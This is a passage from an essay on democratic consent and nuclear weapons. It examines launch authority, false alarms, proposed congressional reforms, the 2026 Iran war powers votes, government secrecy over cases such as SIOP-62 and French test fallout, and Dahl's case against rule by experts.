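British prime ministers write their letters of last resort before any attack is under way. A prime minister could discuss the letter with the cabinet for a week, or show it to a few senior members of parliament, and it would be in the submarine's safe just as early as if the prime minister had written it alone. The practice shows that a country can prepare to retaliate without a rapid decision. Prime ministers write the letters alone for other reasons, most importantly secrecy.

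France may have a different solution. In theory its weapons cannot be fired without the president's order, but van Buuren cites evidence that in wartime this power could pass to an unelected official known as the *inconnu de province*, or anonymous provincial. Secrecy protects this official from an enemy, but it also prevents voters from holding the official to account.

Dwight Eisenhower first predelegated nuclear authority in April 1956, when he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had also allowed certain commanders to order a nuclear response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Knight-Boyle records that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, was uneasy about the policy. In January 1961 he warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian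 military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, applied if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The armed forces were then to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, apparently even if one of them had no part in the attack. In October 1968 all the advisers at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson urged him to revise the orders. He did, and among other changes told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. One commander kept a narrow permission to use small nuclear weapons to defend North America until 1992. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, says that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

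Predelegation and a veto both involve more people, but predelegation lets any one of them start a nuclear war, while a veto lets any one of them prevent a launch. The American experience with predelegation therefore provides little evidence against a veto. It does show that presidents have given up some speed for safety, although better warning and communications made this easier.

Van Buuren finds a paradox in the need for speed. Supporters of democracy want an elected leader to give the order, not a surviving officer. But the leader may be dead in half an hour, so the decision has to be made too quickly to involve anyone else. The paradox is less troubling if elected politicians can decide beforehand, as British prime ministers do. Parliament could approve a general rule for retaliation, such as "only after a nuclear weapon has exploded on our territory", and leave the submarine commander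 to apply it. Elected politicians would then have decided without hurry, though they could not consider the circumstances of the particular attack.

### Warnings that turn out to be false

A country that is ready to launch within minutes can also do so by mistake. The United States has had many false warnings of nuclear attack, mostly during the Cold War. In November 1979 screens at American command centres showed a huge Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.

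In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way and that "This is not a drill." Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The armed forces had detected nothing, so the mistake is weak evidence about the warnings a president would receive. Knight-Boyle asks what might have happened if the false alarm had come during a crisis with a nuclear-armed enemy, when people might have suspected that a cyberattack had blinded the military's sensors.

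Warning technology has improved since the Cold War, but some new weapons make warnings harder to interpret. Sensors cannot distinguish a missile carrying a nuclear warhead from one carrying a conventional warhead. A hypersonic glide vehicle can change course after it separates from its rocket, so warning teams may not be able to predict its target. American intelligence also indicated in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which early warning depends on. Weaver says that a president can have very high confidence in a warning, but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

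Petrov and the American officers had time to doubt what they saw. Giving a second person a veto would add another chance for doubt, but only if that person was willing to question the evidence. Two leaders on the same call would hear the same briefing from the same officers and might easily make the same mistake.

### Reforms and their blind spots

The best-known proposed reform is the Markey–Lieu bill. The 2019 version would have barred the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their use. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Even then, the president could veto it.

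Knight-Boyle sees several problems: lawyers might argue over what counts as first use, presidents often fight without Congress's approval anyway, and the bill could interfere with a president's constitutional power to command the armed forces during a war. The last is the most serious. Congress could reply that withholding permission for nuclear weapons would limit the kind of war it had authorised rather than direct a battle, but the courts have never settled the point.

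Two other proposals would involve members of the president's cabinet. Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Columbia professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that an order came from the president, and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Their rule would not apply during an enemy attack. Knight-Boyle expects disputes over when that exception applies, which could confuse the chain of command during a crisis.

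| Reform | Who else would have to act | Would it restrain deliberate first use? | Would it prevent a launch after a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress | Yes | No |
| Peters bill | Defence secretary | Yes, if the secretary was willing to refuse | No |
| Betts and Waxman's certification | Defence secretary and attorney general | Yes, if either was willing to refuse | Probably not |
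| A veto over every launch | One or more other leaders | Yes | Sometimes |
| No launch on warning | Nobody | No | Yes |

The first three reforms avoid the objection about speed because they do not restrict retaliation, but for the same reason they would do little about false alarms. A president who believes a false warning thinks the enemy has already launched, and the Markey–Lieu bill lets the president decide whether that has happened. The bill would give citizens' representatives a say over deliberate first use, where the gap in consent is widest. To reduce the danger of a launch based on a false alarm, a country would need either a veto that also covered retaliation or a rule against launching on warning.

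### What shared authority cost the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the best historical test of a veto that applied even to retaliation. In 1977 the CIA learned that several people had to authorise a Soviet launch. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told him that retaliation was probably "a three-man collegial decision". Brzezinski wrote that the Soviet Union might find it very hard to launch while under attack unless the three stayed constantly in touch, with "no separate vacations".

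In his essay for Jackson and colleagues, Green argues that this arrangement was expensive because the Soviet Union had to buy many more weapons and warning systems than it would otherwise have needed, in case an attack killed some of its leaders. Its generals pressed hard for a greater ability to launch on warning, and the resulting quarrel contributed to the removal of Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff. When the Americans learned of the arrangement, they concluded from this and other intelligence that Soviet forces were more vulnerable than they had thought, and they adopted a more aggressive nuclear posture in Carter's last three years.

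These drawbacks are real, and one is a particular problem for reformers. If a veto makes generals more anxious to launch on warning, it may bring back some of the danger of false alarms that it was meant to reduce. But Green acknowledges that the Soviet command system also had technical weaknesses, and he does not show how much of the trouble came from requiring several people to agree. The same safeguard might cause fewer problems in a country with more submarines at sea and better communications.

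Involving three people also did not make the Soviet system more democratic, because none of them had won a free election. Shared authority reduces the danger that one person will make a terrible mistake, but it adds to democratic legitimacy only if the additional people answer to the public in some way or the public has approved the arrangement.

### When is a veto worth having?

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a serious false alarm has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and that a leader deciding alone would wrongly launch in 10% of such alarms. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch would then be 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

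Now suppose a second person has a veto but would go along with the leader's mistake one time in five. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch falls to 0.2% × 0.2 = 0.04%, a reduction of 0.16 percentage points. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one falls from about 9.5% to about 2%.

The veto might also make an enemy more willing to attack. If a mistaken launch and an enemy attack are equally bad, the veto is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of an attack by less than 0.16 percentage points. How demanding that condition is depends on how likely an attack already was. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the veto would do more harm than good if it made an attack about a third more likely. At 0.1%, it would have to make an attack more than two and a half times as likely.

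The result depends on who holds the veto. A loyal appointee who went along with the leader's mistake nine times in ten would reduce the yearly risk only from 0.2% to 0.18%, so even a very small loss of deterrence would outweigh the benefit. A rule against launching on warning would remove the entire 0.2% if leaders kept to it, but the country would have to ask how much deterrence it had lost by accepting that its silos might be destroyed.

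Nobody knows the real figures, and a critic could choose others that made the veto look better or worse. But defenders of sole authority usually say only that a veto would weaken deterrence. They need to show that it would raise the risk of deterrence failing by more than it lowered the risk of a mistake, and neither Green nor Whitlark tries to estimate either change. The calculation also treats the two disasters as differing only in probability. Someone who cares about consent might accept a slightly higher total risk under a procedure that citizens had approved.

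### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began bombing Iran, and some people feared that Donald Trump would order a nuclear strike. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the strike would have been first use, and no incoming nuclear missile would have forced the president to hurry. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned that Trump had many of the psychological characteristics that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

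Congress had not authorised the Iran war. A 1973 law gives presidents 60 days to obtain approval for hostilities or end them. When the 60 days ran out, Trump told Congress in a letter that the deadline did not apply because hostilities had "terminated". But PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that the letter also made clear that the war might be far from over.

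On 3 June the House of Representatives voted 215 to 208 to withdraw American forces from the Iran war unless Congress approved it. According to Daily Sabah's *House passes resolution to halt Iran war in rare Trump rebuke* (2026), the resolution made an exception for defending the United States or an ally against an imminent attack. The Markey–Lieu bill similarly distinguishes starting a fight from responding to one, although it is easier to dispute whether an attack is imminent than whether a nuclear attack has already begun.

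The Senate approved the resolution on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with the support of four Republicans (Michigan Public, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026). A similar attempt had failed by 47 to 48 a week earlier (DeCamp, *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The same four Republicans supported both, so the result probably depended on which senators were present.

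The White House said Congress's vote to halt the Iran war had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). This claim had some legal basis, because the resolution was of a kind that does not go to the president. Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* explains that, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, such a measure has legal force only if the president has had the chance to sign or veto it. Trump vetoed two earlier resolutions in his first term, as PolitiFact notes, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. If the ruling applies to wars, Congress needs two thirds of both houses to stop a war that a president began without asking it.

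A ceasefire between the United States and Iran had collapsed by 8 July, according to *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (Turse, 2026). On 23 July the House voted against the war again, by 214 to 208, but a separate attempt in the Senate failed by 47 to 49, as NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* reports. A 60-day agreement between the two countries expired in August without a permanent settlement.

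Congress had months to act, so speed had nothing to do with its failure to control this war. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a different reason for leaving the decision to the president. He told a House committee that the Iranians would take a vote against the war to mean that Trump "no longer has any leverage". Senator Tim Kaine thought a vote might instead press Trump to negotiate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later events do not show who was right, since the two countries had been negotiating before the vote and still had no lasting settlement two months after it. But Rubio's argument would apply to a vote on any war, fast or slow, and Americans gave Congress the power to declare war knowing that enemies could hear the debate.

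Trump has repeatedly said that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. At the end of August he called the idea "a stupid question", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). These statements make a strike less likely, but they are not legally binding. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that more than 200 organisations were still asking Congress at the start of November to prevent a nuclear attack.

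The votes on Iran also show why it matters whether Congress must approve first use in advance or may only object to it. A president can now act while Congress is divided, but the Markey–Lieu bill would prevent the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress agreed. When a few absent senators can change the result, that difference may well matter more than how fast Congress can vote.

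## Does the need for secrecy justify keeping citizens out?

Marco Rubio objected to a vote on the Iran war because of what the enemy would learn from it, not because of the time it would take. Governments make the same objection to open debate about nuclear weapons. It is harder to answer than the objection about speed, because the enemy could follow the debate even if the public had months to deliberate. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who says that citizens cannot evaluate some policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". But citizens also cannot consent to a policy they have never heard of. How far secrecy conflicts with consent depends on what the government is hiding.

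### Four kinds of secret

Governments have a strong reason to hide weapon designs, since someone could use them to build a bomb, and few voters need the details to judge a policy. But it is hard to decide where secrecy should stop. Van Buuren describes how the United States declared all information about building nuclear weapons "born secret", even if someone had worked it out from unclassified sources, so nobody could know in advance what the rule covered. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public material and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

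The case for hiding the location and weak points of nuclear forces is just as good. People who want leaders to have more time before retaliating should also want submarines to stay hidden. But governments also use this reason to hide information that it doesn't justify hiding. According to van Buuren, India hides even the cost of its nuclear energy programme. Secrecy that protects intelligence can also mislead voters. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. President Dwight Eisenhower had secret spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on it, but he did not publish them.

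Governments also hide what a president or prime minister would actually do in a war. This is the hardest case, because both voters and the enemy need to know it more than almost anything else.

Finally, governments hide facts that would embarrass them. Van Buuren reports that American officials denied accidents with nuclear weapons and distorted the record of them to seem infallible. Such facts would usually help voters a great deal while giving an enemy little. Hardly anyone defends hiding them, but the officials who want to avoid embarrassment are often the ones who decide what to classify, and they can cite one of the accepted reasons for secrecy. Because nobody knows exactly how much secrecy a deterrent needs, officials can always argue for a little more.

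### What a leader would really do

Retaliation may be mere revenge, and a first strike on a nuclear-armed enemy invites destruction, so a sensible leader might resolve never to launch. But an enemy who knew this would have much less to fear, so the leader has to seem willing to launch. Because voters hear the same speeches as the enemy, the bluff would mislead them too.

In July 2016 a member of parliament asked Britain's new prime minister, Theresa May, whether she was prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said "Yes", and explained that a deterrent works only if enemies know the government would use it. A prime minister who had privately decided never to fire would have had to give the same answer, so listeners couldn't tell from hers what she would write in her letters to the submarine commanders.

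A candidate for office who wants to abolish nuclear weapons can say so, but one who wants to keep them as a deterrent must say he would launch them, whether or not he would. Van Buuren concludes that a vote for such a candidate cannot count as consent to a launch. If voters suspect a bluff, some will vote for a candidate who would in fact launch. If they believe every candidate, those who want the threat but oppose carrying it out have nobody to vote for.

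Leaders sometimes hold views that differ from their country's stated policy. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, revealed in 1983 that he had privately advised Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. At the time, NATO was relying on the threat to use them first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. If McNamara was right about the two presidents, they had privately sided with the voters who opposed first use, without voters on either side knowing.

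The public as a whole can face the same problem. If most citizens are willing to use the weapons, or want to scrap them, they can say so and their government can act on it. But suppose most want an enemy to fear retaliation and also want their own leader never to carry it out. A referendum showing this would reveal to the enemy that the threat was empty, and even an open debate might do so. Only people who hold this middle position have to keep quiet to get what they want, and van Buuren calls their situation a democratic paradox.

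The paradox is narrower than it looks, because permission to launch is different from the intention to do so. Parliament could forbid first use and set a rule for retaliation without asking whether the prime minister would ever retaliate. An enemy who knew the rule would still have to guess whether the prime minister would launch when it allowed it. Van Buuren objects that a government cannot specify when nuclear use is justified without weakening its threats against anything that falls short of that line. That is true, and a country that forbade first use would give up its nuclear threat against a conventional invasion. Citizens should therefore draw the line carefully, but they can weigh that loss in public, as they weigh other losses of security, so it does not justify excluding them from the decision.

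### Is it enough to have the weapons?

A more ambitious reply is that leaders do not need to bluff. According to the theory of existential deterrence, an arsenal deters simply by existing, because no enemy could be certain that its owner would not use it. Thomas Schelling and Kenneth Waltz similarly claim that retaliation can deter even when it is uncertain.

An attack is worth making only if the enemy's gain, *G*, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of retaliation as the enemy sees it and *L* is what it would lose if the victim retaliated. Any *p* above *G*/*L* therefore deters the enemy. If it would lose 100 times what it hoped to gain, a chance of just over 1% is enough. A leader whose speeches convinced nobody might still seem at least that likely to strike back in grief or anger. But a desperate government that expects to be destroyed anyway has little to lose by attacking,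 and even near-certain retaliation might not stop it.

If the theory is right, a government could be far more open. It could publish what its weapons cost, how its leaders behaved in past crises and whether they disagreed, because the enemy would still have some doubt. Van Buuren thinks accountability for nuclear policy would then become largely possible, short of a nuclear war.

The theory is less helpful to citizens who want the weapons never to be fired. They would need to be sure that their government would obey them, while the enemy remained unsure. Van Buuren compares this to "doublethink", though she does not consider it impossible, since a public might believe that even an unrealistic threat will frighten an enemy. But that belief becomes harder to sustain as democratic control improves. If voters could make certain that no leader would launch, and the enemy could see this, *p* would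 fall to zero. Under existential deterrence, a government could therefore give up most of its secrets, but voters could not publicly rule out every launch and still keep the deterrent.

### Thompson's test

Thompson (1999) answered this difficulty himself by separating a secret from the rules for keeping it. Citizens must know what kind of thing their government is hiding and why, though not the secret itself, and they must be able to debate the rules and approve or change them. Thompson calls this openness about the rules "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy" (quoted in Mokrosinska 2022, *Necessary but Illegitimate*). The government must also disclose the secret later, so that citizens can judge what officials did. Undercover policing can meet both conditions. A published law says when the police may infiltrate a gang, nobody publishes the officer's name, and the evidence comes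 out at the trial.

The test requires the rules to be authorised in advance and officials to account afterwards for what they did under them. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) describes the same idea as a sequence. People first decide how much openness to give up. Later, they may not know enough to say whether they approve of what the government is doing. Later still, they find out and judge it.

Pozen's distinction between shallow and deep secrets shows when the sequence breaks down. People know that a shallow secret exists, but they do not suspect a deep one. How deep a secret is depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The position of a missile submarine is a shallow secret, since everyone knows that the navy is hiding it. The permission Eisenhower gave his commanders to use nuclear weapons without him was a much deeper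 one, because voters did not know there was anything to ask about.

Pozen argues that people can authorise shallow secrets in advance, but he doubts that they can authorise deep ones. They could not set limits on a secret they would never know existed, or punish anyone for exceeding those limits. He compares a law letting the president keep deep secrets to a vote to give up the right to vote. Officials may sincerely believe that the public would approve if it knew, but they have little basis for this belief because they could test it only by telling more people.

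Mokrosinska thinks even Thompson's test is too permissive. A government that appeals to necessity can always claim that a new emergency justifies going beyond the last limit, and officials usually decide what counts as an emergency. For example, the British government used a power meant for exceptional cases to veto the release of cabinet minutes from March 2003 about the invasion of Iraq. The country's information commissioner, an independent regulator, warned that the most important meetings would always turn out to be exceptional. Mokrosinska argues that people may later be glad that a necessary secret was kept without having authorised it, so she calls such secrets "vindicated" rather than legitimate. She criticises Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends the secrecy of the wartime project to build the first atomic bombs by arguing that American democracy had to survive. On her account, its survival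 could at most vindicate the project.

Mokrosinska's objection is strong against officials who say only that secrecy is necessary. It is weaker against a specific rule, such as one that keeps submarine patrols secret for 20 years, because the rule does not depend on anybody declaring an emergency. Her earlier work, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), supports this. It argues that a legislature that decides what information citizens are entitled to see also decides what the government may withhold, so the same democratic process can establish both. A nuclear secret should therefore be judged by whether anyone outside the government had a chance to set its limits.

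### Two British secrets

On 8 January 1947 Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. They did not tell the rest of the cabinet, and Attlee later explained that he had not trusted some of his colleagues with such secrets. Parliament learned of the project in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in a brief answer to a question and refused to say more. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he discovered that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the project without Parliament realising it. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

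The British government kept its 1947 decision to build an atomic bomb secret for 16 months. Voters had approved no rule that allowed six ministers to make this decision alone, and the rest of the cabinet could not object to a policy it did not know about. The government disclosed the project almost two years before the general election of February 1950, so anyone who opposed the bomb could have voted accordingly, but voters still did not know what it cost. An enemy would probably have gained little from hearing in 1947 that Britain, which had helped to build the first atomic bombs, intended to make its own, so ministers could have announced the decision and kept the design secret.

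Chevaline was a project to help Britain's submarine-launched missiles get past the Soviet defences around Moscow. Conservative and Labour governments kept it from Parliament through most of the 1970s, while its estimated cost rose from £175 million to about £1 billion. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, announced it in January 1980. Britain held three general elections in the meantime, and before one of them Labour promised not to move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Labour ministers could argue that Chevaline merely improved an existing missile, but voters had no chance to consider whether this was true.

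Secrecy about Chevaline had a better justification than secrecy about the decision to build a bomb. A large public budget for getting past Moscow's defences would have exposed a real weakness by suggesting that the existing missiles might fail. But the government could have told a few members of parliament in confidence, as Pozen recommends for secrets that ministers cannot publish. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, could then have asked why the cost was rising. In 1982 the committee complained that nobody had told it. By then most of the money had been spent, so the disclosure was mainly useful as a lesson for the next project.

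### The plan to strike 295 cities

In 1960 the American armed forces merged their separate nuclear war plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, whose first version was called SIOP-62. The following June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that using the full American force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, half its population, along with 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) published the estimates 50 years later, after the government declassified them. The full force would have struck 295 cities. The smaller force on alert had 1,706 weapons for 725 aiming points, because planners wanted to be 95% certain of destroying the targets that most threatened the United States.

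Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon analyst who later leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, obtained a different estimate that spring. *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*, in The Vindicator, describes a graph that began at 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China on the first day and rose to 325 million after six months because of fallout. Ellsberg later put the total at around 600 million, including about 100 million people in Western Europe, whose governments were America's allies. The historian William Burr, in an article on official casualty estimates (2023), notes that nobody has found the document behind this figure. The Joint Chiefs' report is therefore better evidence, and it still predicts more than 210 million deaths.

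Few civilians knew much about the plan. Ellsberg recalled that the Joint Chiefs had forbidden officers to mention even the title of their general war plan to civilian officials in the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 in September 1961, almost eight months after he took office. Four months later, he was still asking them what the plan would do to Poland. Their reply was still secret when Unredacted described the exchange half a century later.

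Voters knew that the United States would retaliate massively, so the existence of a war plan was not a deep secret. But they did not know how many people the plan would kill, or that it treated the Soviet Union and China as a single bloc. Born quotes Robert Dahl's judgement that on the crucial choices about nuclear strategy "no public opinion existed". The public could hardly have formed one without knowing something as basic as how many people the plan would kill.

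The government had good reason to hide the aiming points and the Joint Chiefs' admission that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet Union's strategic forces. It had less reason to hide the expected deaths, because an enemy who knew them would not have learned where to hide a missile and might have been more frightened. The best argument for hiding them is that a threat to kill 200 million people may be less believable than a threat to kill fewer. Richard Nixon's government looked for smaller strike options in the 1970s partly for that reason. But the Soviet Union could work out roughly what thousands of American weapons would do to its cities, so secrecy mostly affected people who could not make that estimate themselves.

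Officials also hid estimates of American deaths. In 1958 a secret committee calculated that a Soviet attack three years later would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans. The committee concluded, Burr reports, that after both sides had fired, "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". Its findings stayed secret for more than half a century, according to Truthout's *Briefing the President but Keeping the Public in the Dark*. Before voting in 1960, Americans might reasonably have wanted to know that their government could expect 50 million of them to die and still judge that the United States would have the advantage.

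The delay was typical. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, a figure van Buuren takes from the historian Matthew Connelly. At that average, someone who approved a plan at 45 would be 102 before the public could read about it. The average leaves out documents that are still closed, which include almost all casualty estimates from the 1980s onwards. When the National Security Archive, the Washington research institute that runs Unredacted, published early histories of the war plan, the government had never released any version of the plan itself.

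Disclosure after 57 years helps historians and may teach later governments something, but it cannot serve the purpose Thompson had in mind, because the officials responsible have left office and most of the voters they served are dead. Secrecy may have weakened presidents as well as voters. Burr records that in the 1980s target planners were still producing options that used large numbers of weapons, although presidents had been trying for years to scale the plans back.

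### Fallout over Tahiti

Everybody in French Polynesia knew that France was testing nuclear weapons there, but the authorities hid how much fallout reached the inhabited islands. On 17 July 1974, the cloud from a test called Centaure did not rise as high as forecast, and the wind carried it to Tahiti, where most of the islanders lived. It took about two days to arrive. Officials tracked it but did not warn the population, and the military records of the event remained closed until 2013. Van Buuren notes that this kind of secrecy contributed to the radioactive poisoning of thousands of civilians.

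France had a real secret to protect, because scientists can learn something about a bomb's design from its debris. But foreign ships and aircraft could collect debris downwind, while a family in Tahiti could not measure the radioactivity in its milk. Two days was enough time to tell people to stay indoors and avoid fresh food. Publishing the radiation levels would have told French citizens a great deal about what the tests were doing to them without revealing much about the weapon.

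This secret fails Thompson's test more clearly than SIOP-62 does. The people it endangered had no say in the rule that kept it, and they could not have approved a rule that let officials watch a radioactive cloud approach without warning them. When a secret itself endangers citizens, later disclosure cannot replace a warning. The people of Tahiti needed the information immediately to protect themselves, rather than to hold a minister responsible at the next election. The disclosure came 39 years later, too late for anyone to avoid the exposure.

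### A closed briefing in 2026

In September 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee held a closed briefing on defence strategy. According to *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in testimony that the Pentagon was "increasing options available to the President" for responding to a nuclear crisis. Klippenstein, an independent journalist, published the testimony at the end of the month. He complains that neither Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, nor any other senator had mentioned the change in public.

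The policy was not a deep secret. Another Pentagon official had told Congress in April that the country needed a new nuclear missile for its ships and submarines, and Colby had spoken openly in May about defending interests that were important but not essential to national survival. Elected members of both parties also knew more about this change than their predecessors had known about SIOP-62. Pozen argues that telling legislators makes a secret more democratic even if the public never learns its contents, because people with different constituencies and loyalties can then question it. The briefing also partly met Rachel Whitlark's proposal that officials discuss possible conflicts with Congress well before a crisis.

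But senators who cannot discuss what they have heard cannot easily find out what their voters think of it. The extra options matter to voters because a president who might decide against an enormous strike might think a small one worth the risk. Supporters say smaller options make the threat more credible, and critics fear they make a launch more likely. Both could be right, and the public could debate the question without knowing any of the targets. Senators could have started that debate before the November elections by confirming only what Klippenstein had already published.

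### Which secrets pass?

The cases suggest that Thompson's test is usually easier to meet for technical details than for decisions and their consequences.

| What the government hides | Could citizens approve a rule for hiding it? | Could disclosure come in time to be useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon designs | Yes, if the rule is narrow and people can tell what it covers | Often not, because an old design may still help someone build a bomb |
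| Location and weak points of forces | Yes | Usually, once the forces have moved or the government has fixed the weakness |
| Leaders' real intentions | Yes, if leaders stay silent; hardly, if they lie | Only with some risk to their successors' threats |
| Embarrassing facts | No | Yes, but officials have every reason to delay it |

Secrecy about weapons' locations and weak points is the easiest to justify. A legislature could approve it openly, set a time limit and let an independent body decide on extensions. Secrecy about designs is harder to justify, since some may have to stay secret indefinitely. Citizens can still accept this, because they don't need to know how to make a bomb to judge whether to have one, what it costs and what it would do.

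Embarrassment does not justify keeping facts secret, because no government could propose a rule allowing it. Voters would not approve a law that let officials hide accidents or overspending to stay popular. Pozen cites Immanuel Kant's principle that a policy affecting other people is unjust if it could not survive being made public, and this rule plainly could not.

Van Buuren thinks that secrecy about intentions fails as well, because a leader cannot admit to bluffing without spoiling the bluff. That is true of a leader who lies, but a country could openly adopt a rule that its leaders never say whether they would launch. The secret would be shallow, because everyone, including the enemy, would know it was being kept. If existential deterrence is even partly right, the enemy's uncertainty would be enough to deter most attacks. Voters would still choose leaders without knowing whether they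 would launch, but they would have agreed to this beforehand, and nobody would have deceived them.

Britain's letters of last resort come close to such a rule. The public knows about the letters but not what any of them orders. Parliament has never voted on the practice, though it could. But officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody will ever be able to judge what May or any of her predecessors ordered. If an archive kept sealed copies and opened them after 30 years, historians and voters could judge those orders. But the copies might also reveal that several prime ministers in a row had ordered their commanders not to retaliate, and an enemy might then draw conclusions about the current one.

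## Would citizens decide better or worse than experts?

A government could publish its casualty estimates and the cost of its weapons, and still argue that specialists should decide nuclear policy because most people would not use the information well. Robert Dahl called rule by a wise few "guardianship". He rejected it even for nuclear weapons, though he thought there was probably no policy for which the case was better.

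### The case for guardians

Deciding whether missiles should stay on alert requires knowing how long it takes to confirm a warning, how many submarines would survive an attack, and how the enemy would interpret a change in alert status. Mistakes may be impossible to correct, because a country that enters a nuclear war by mistake may never hold another election.

Most voters know little about nuclear weapons policy. In February 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute, and the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, surveyed 1,133 American adults, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy* (Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner) reports that only 30% called themselves at least somewhat familiar with the country's nuclear weapons policy, 31% with its targets and 20% with the cost. The survey did not test their knowledge,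 so some may have overstated it. About a third did not want to be involved in nuclear policy at all.

Supporters of guardianship, or rule by experts, would say that voters should defer to experts on nuclear strategy, just as passengers don't vote on how to land a plane. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, finds the idea of guardianship in Plato, Confucius and Lenin's theory of the party. He did not think it was refuted by the brutal and incompetent governments that have often claimed to be guardians, because democracy would fail an equally harsh test.

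Public ignorance also weakens the usual democratic reply that citizens can delegate complicated matters to experts and remain in charge. A homeowner who hires a builder stays in charge because she can inspect the new kitchen and refuse to pay. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes a passage from Dahl's book saying that people who know too little even to set safe terms for the experts have not delegated their authority but "alienated" it, or given it away. Guardians then make the decisions, even though citizens still vote.

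### Dahl's answer

Dahl's main reply was that technical knowledge cannot settle the most important questions about nuclear weapons. Drawing on a 1983 letter by the American Catholic bishops, he listed five moral problems: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified; whether it is right to risk one for the sake of deterrence; when, if ever, a country should use the weapons; which targets it should use them against; and at what point it would be better to surrender than to fight on. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill in Moscow, but her training does not help her decide whether to kill them after Washington has been destroyed. Dahl saw no reason to think that the officials who made nuclear policy were unusually good at such judgements, and suspected that their specialisation might even dull their moral sense.

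Experts also cannot determine which risk is right to take. Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies. The first is more likely to prevent a nuclear war, but if war came it would kill almost every American. The second is less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of war is 1% under the first strategy and 4% under the second. The expected share of the population killed is then about 1% under either (0.01 × 1 and 0.04 × 0.25). Someone who most wants to avoid extinction will choose the second strategy, and someone who most wants to avoid any nuclear war will choose the first. A strategist might help to estimate the two probabilities, though Dahl thought that even experts could only guess at them.

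Experts may not handle risk more consistently than other people. Dahl cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other would have a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first programme, but when the researchers reworded the same options, most people took the gamble. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

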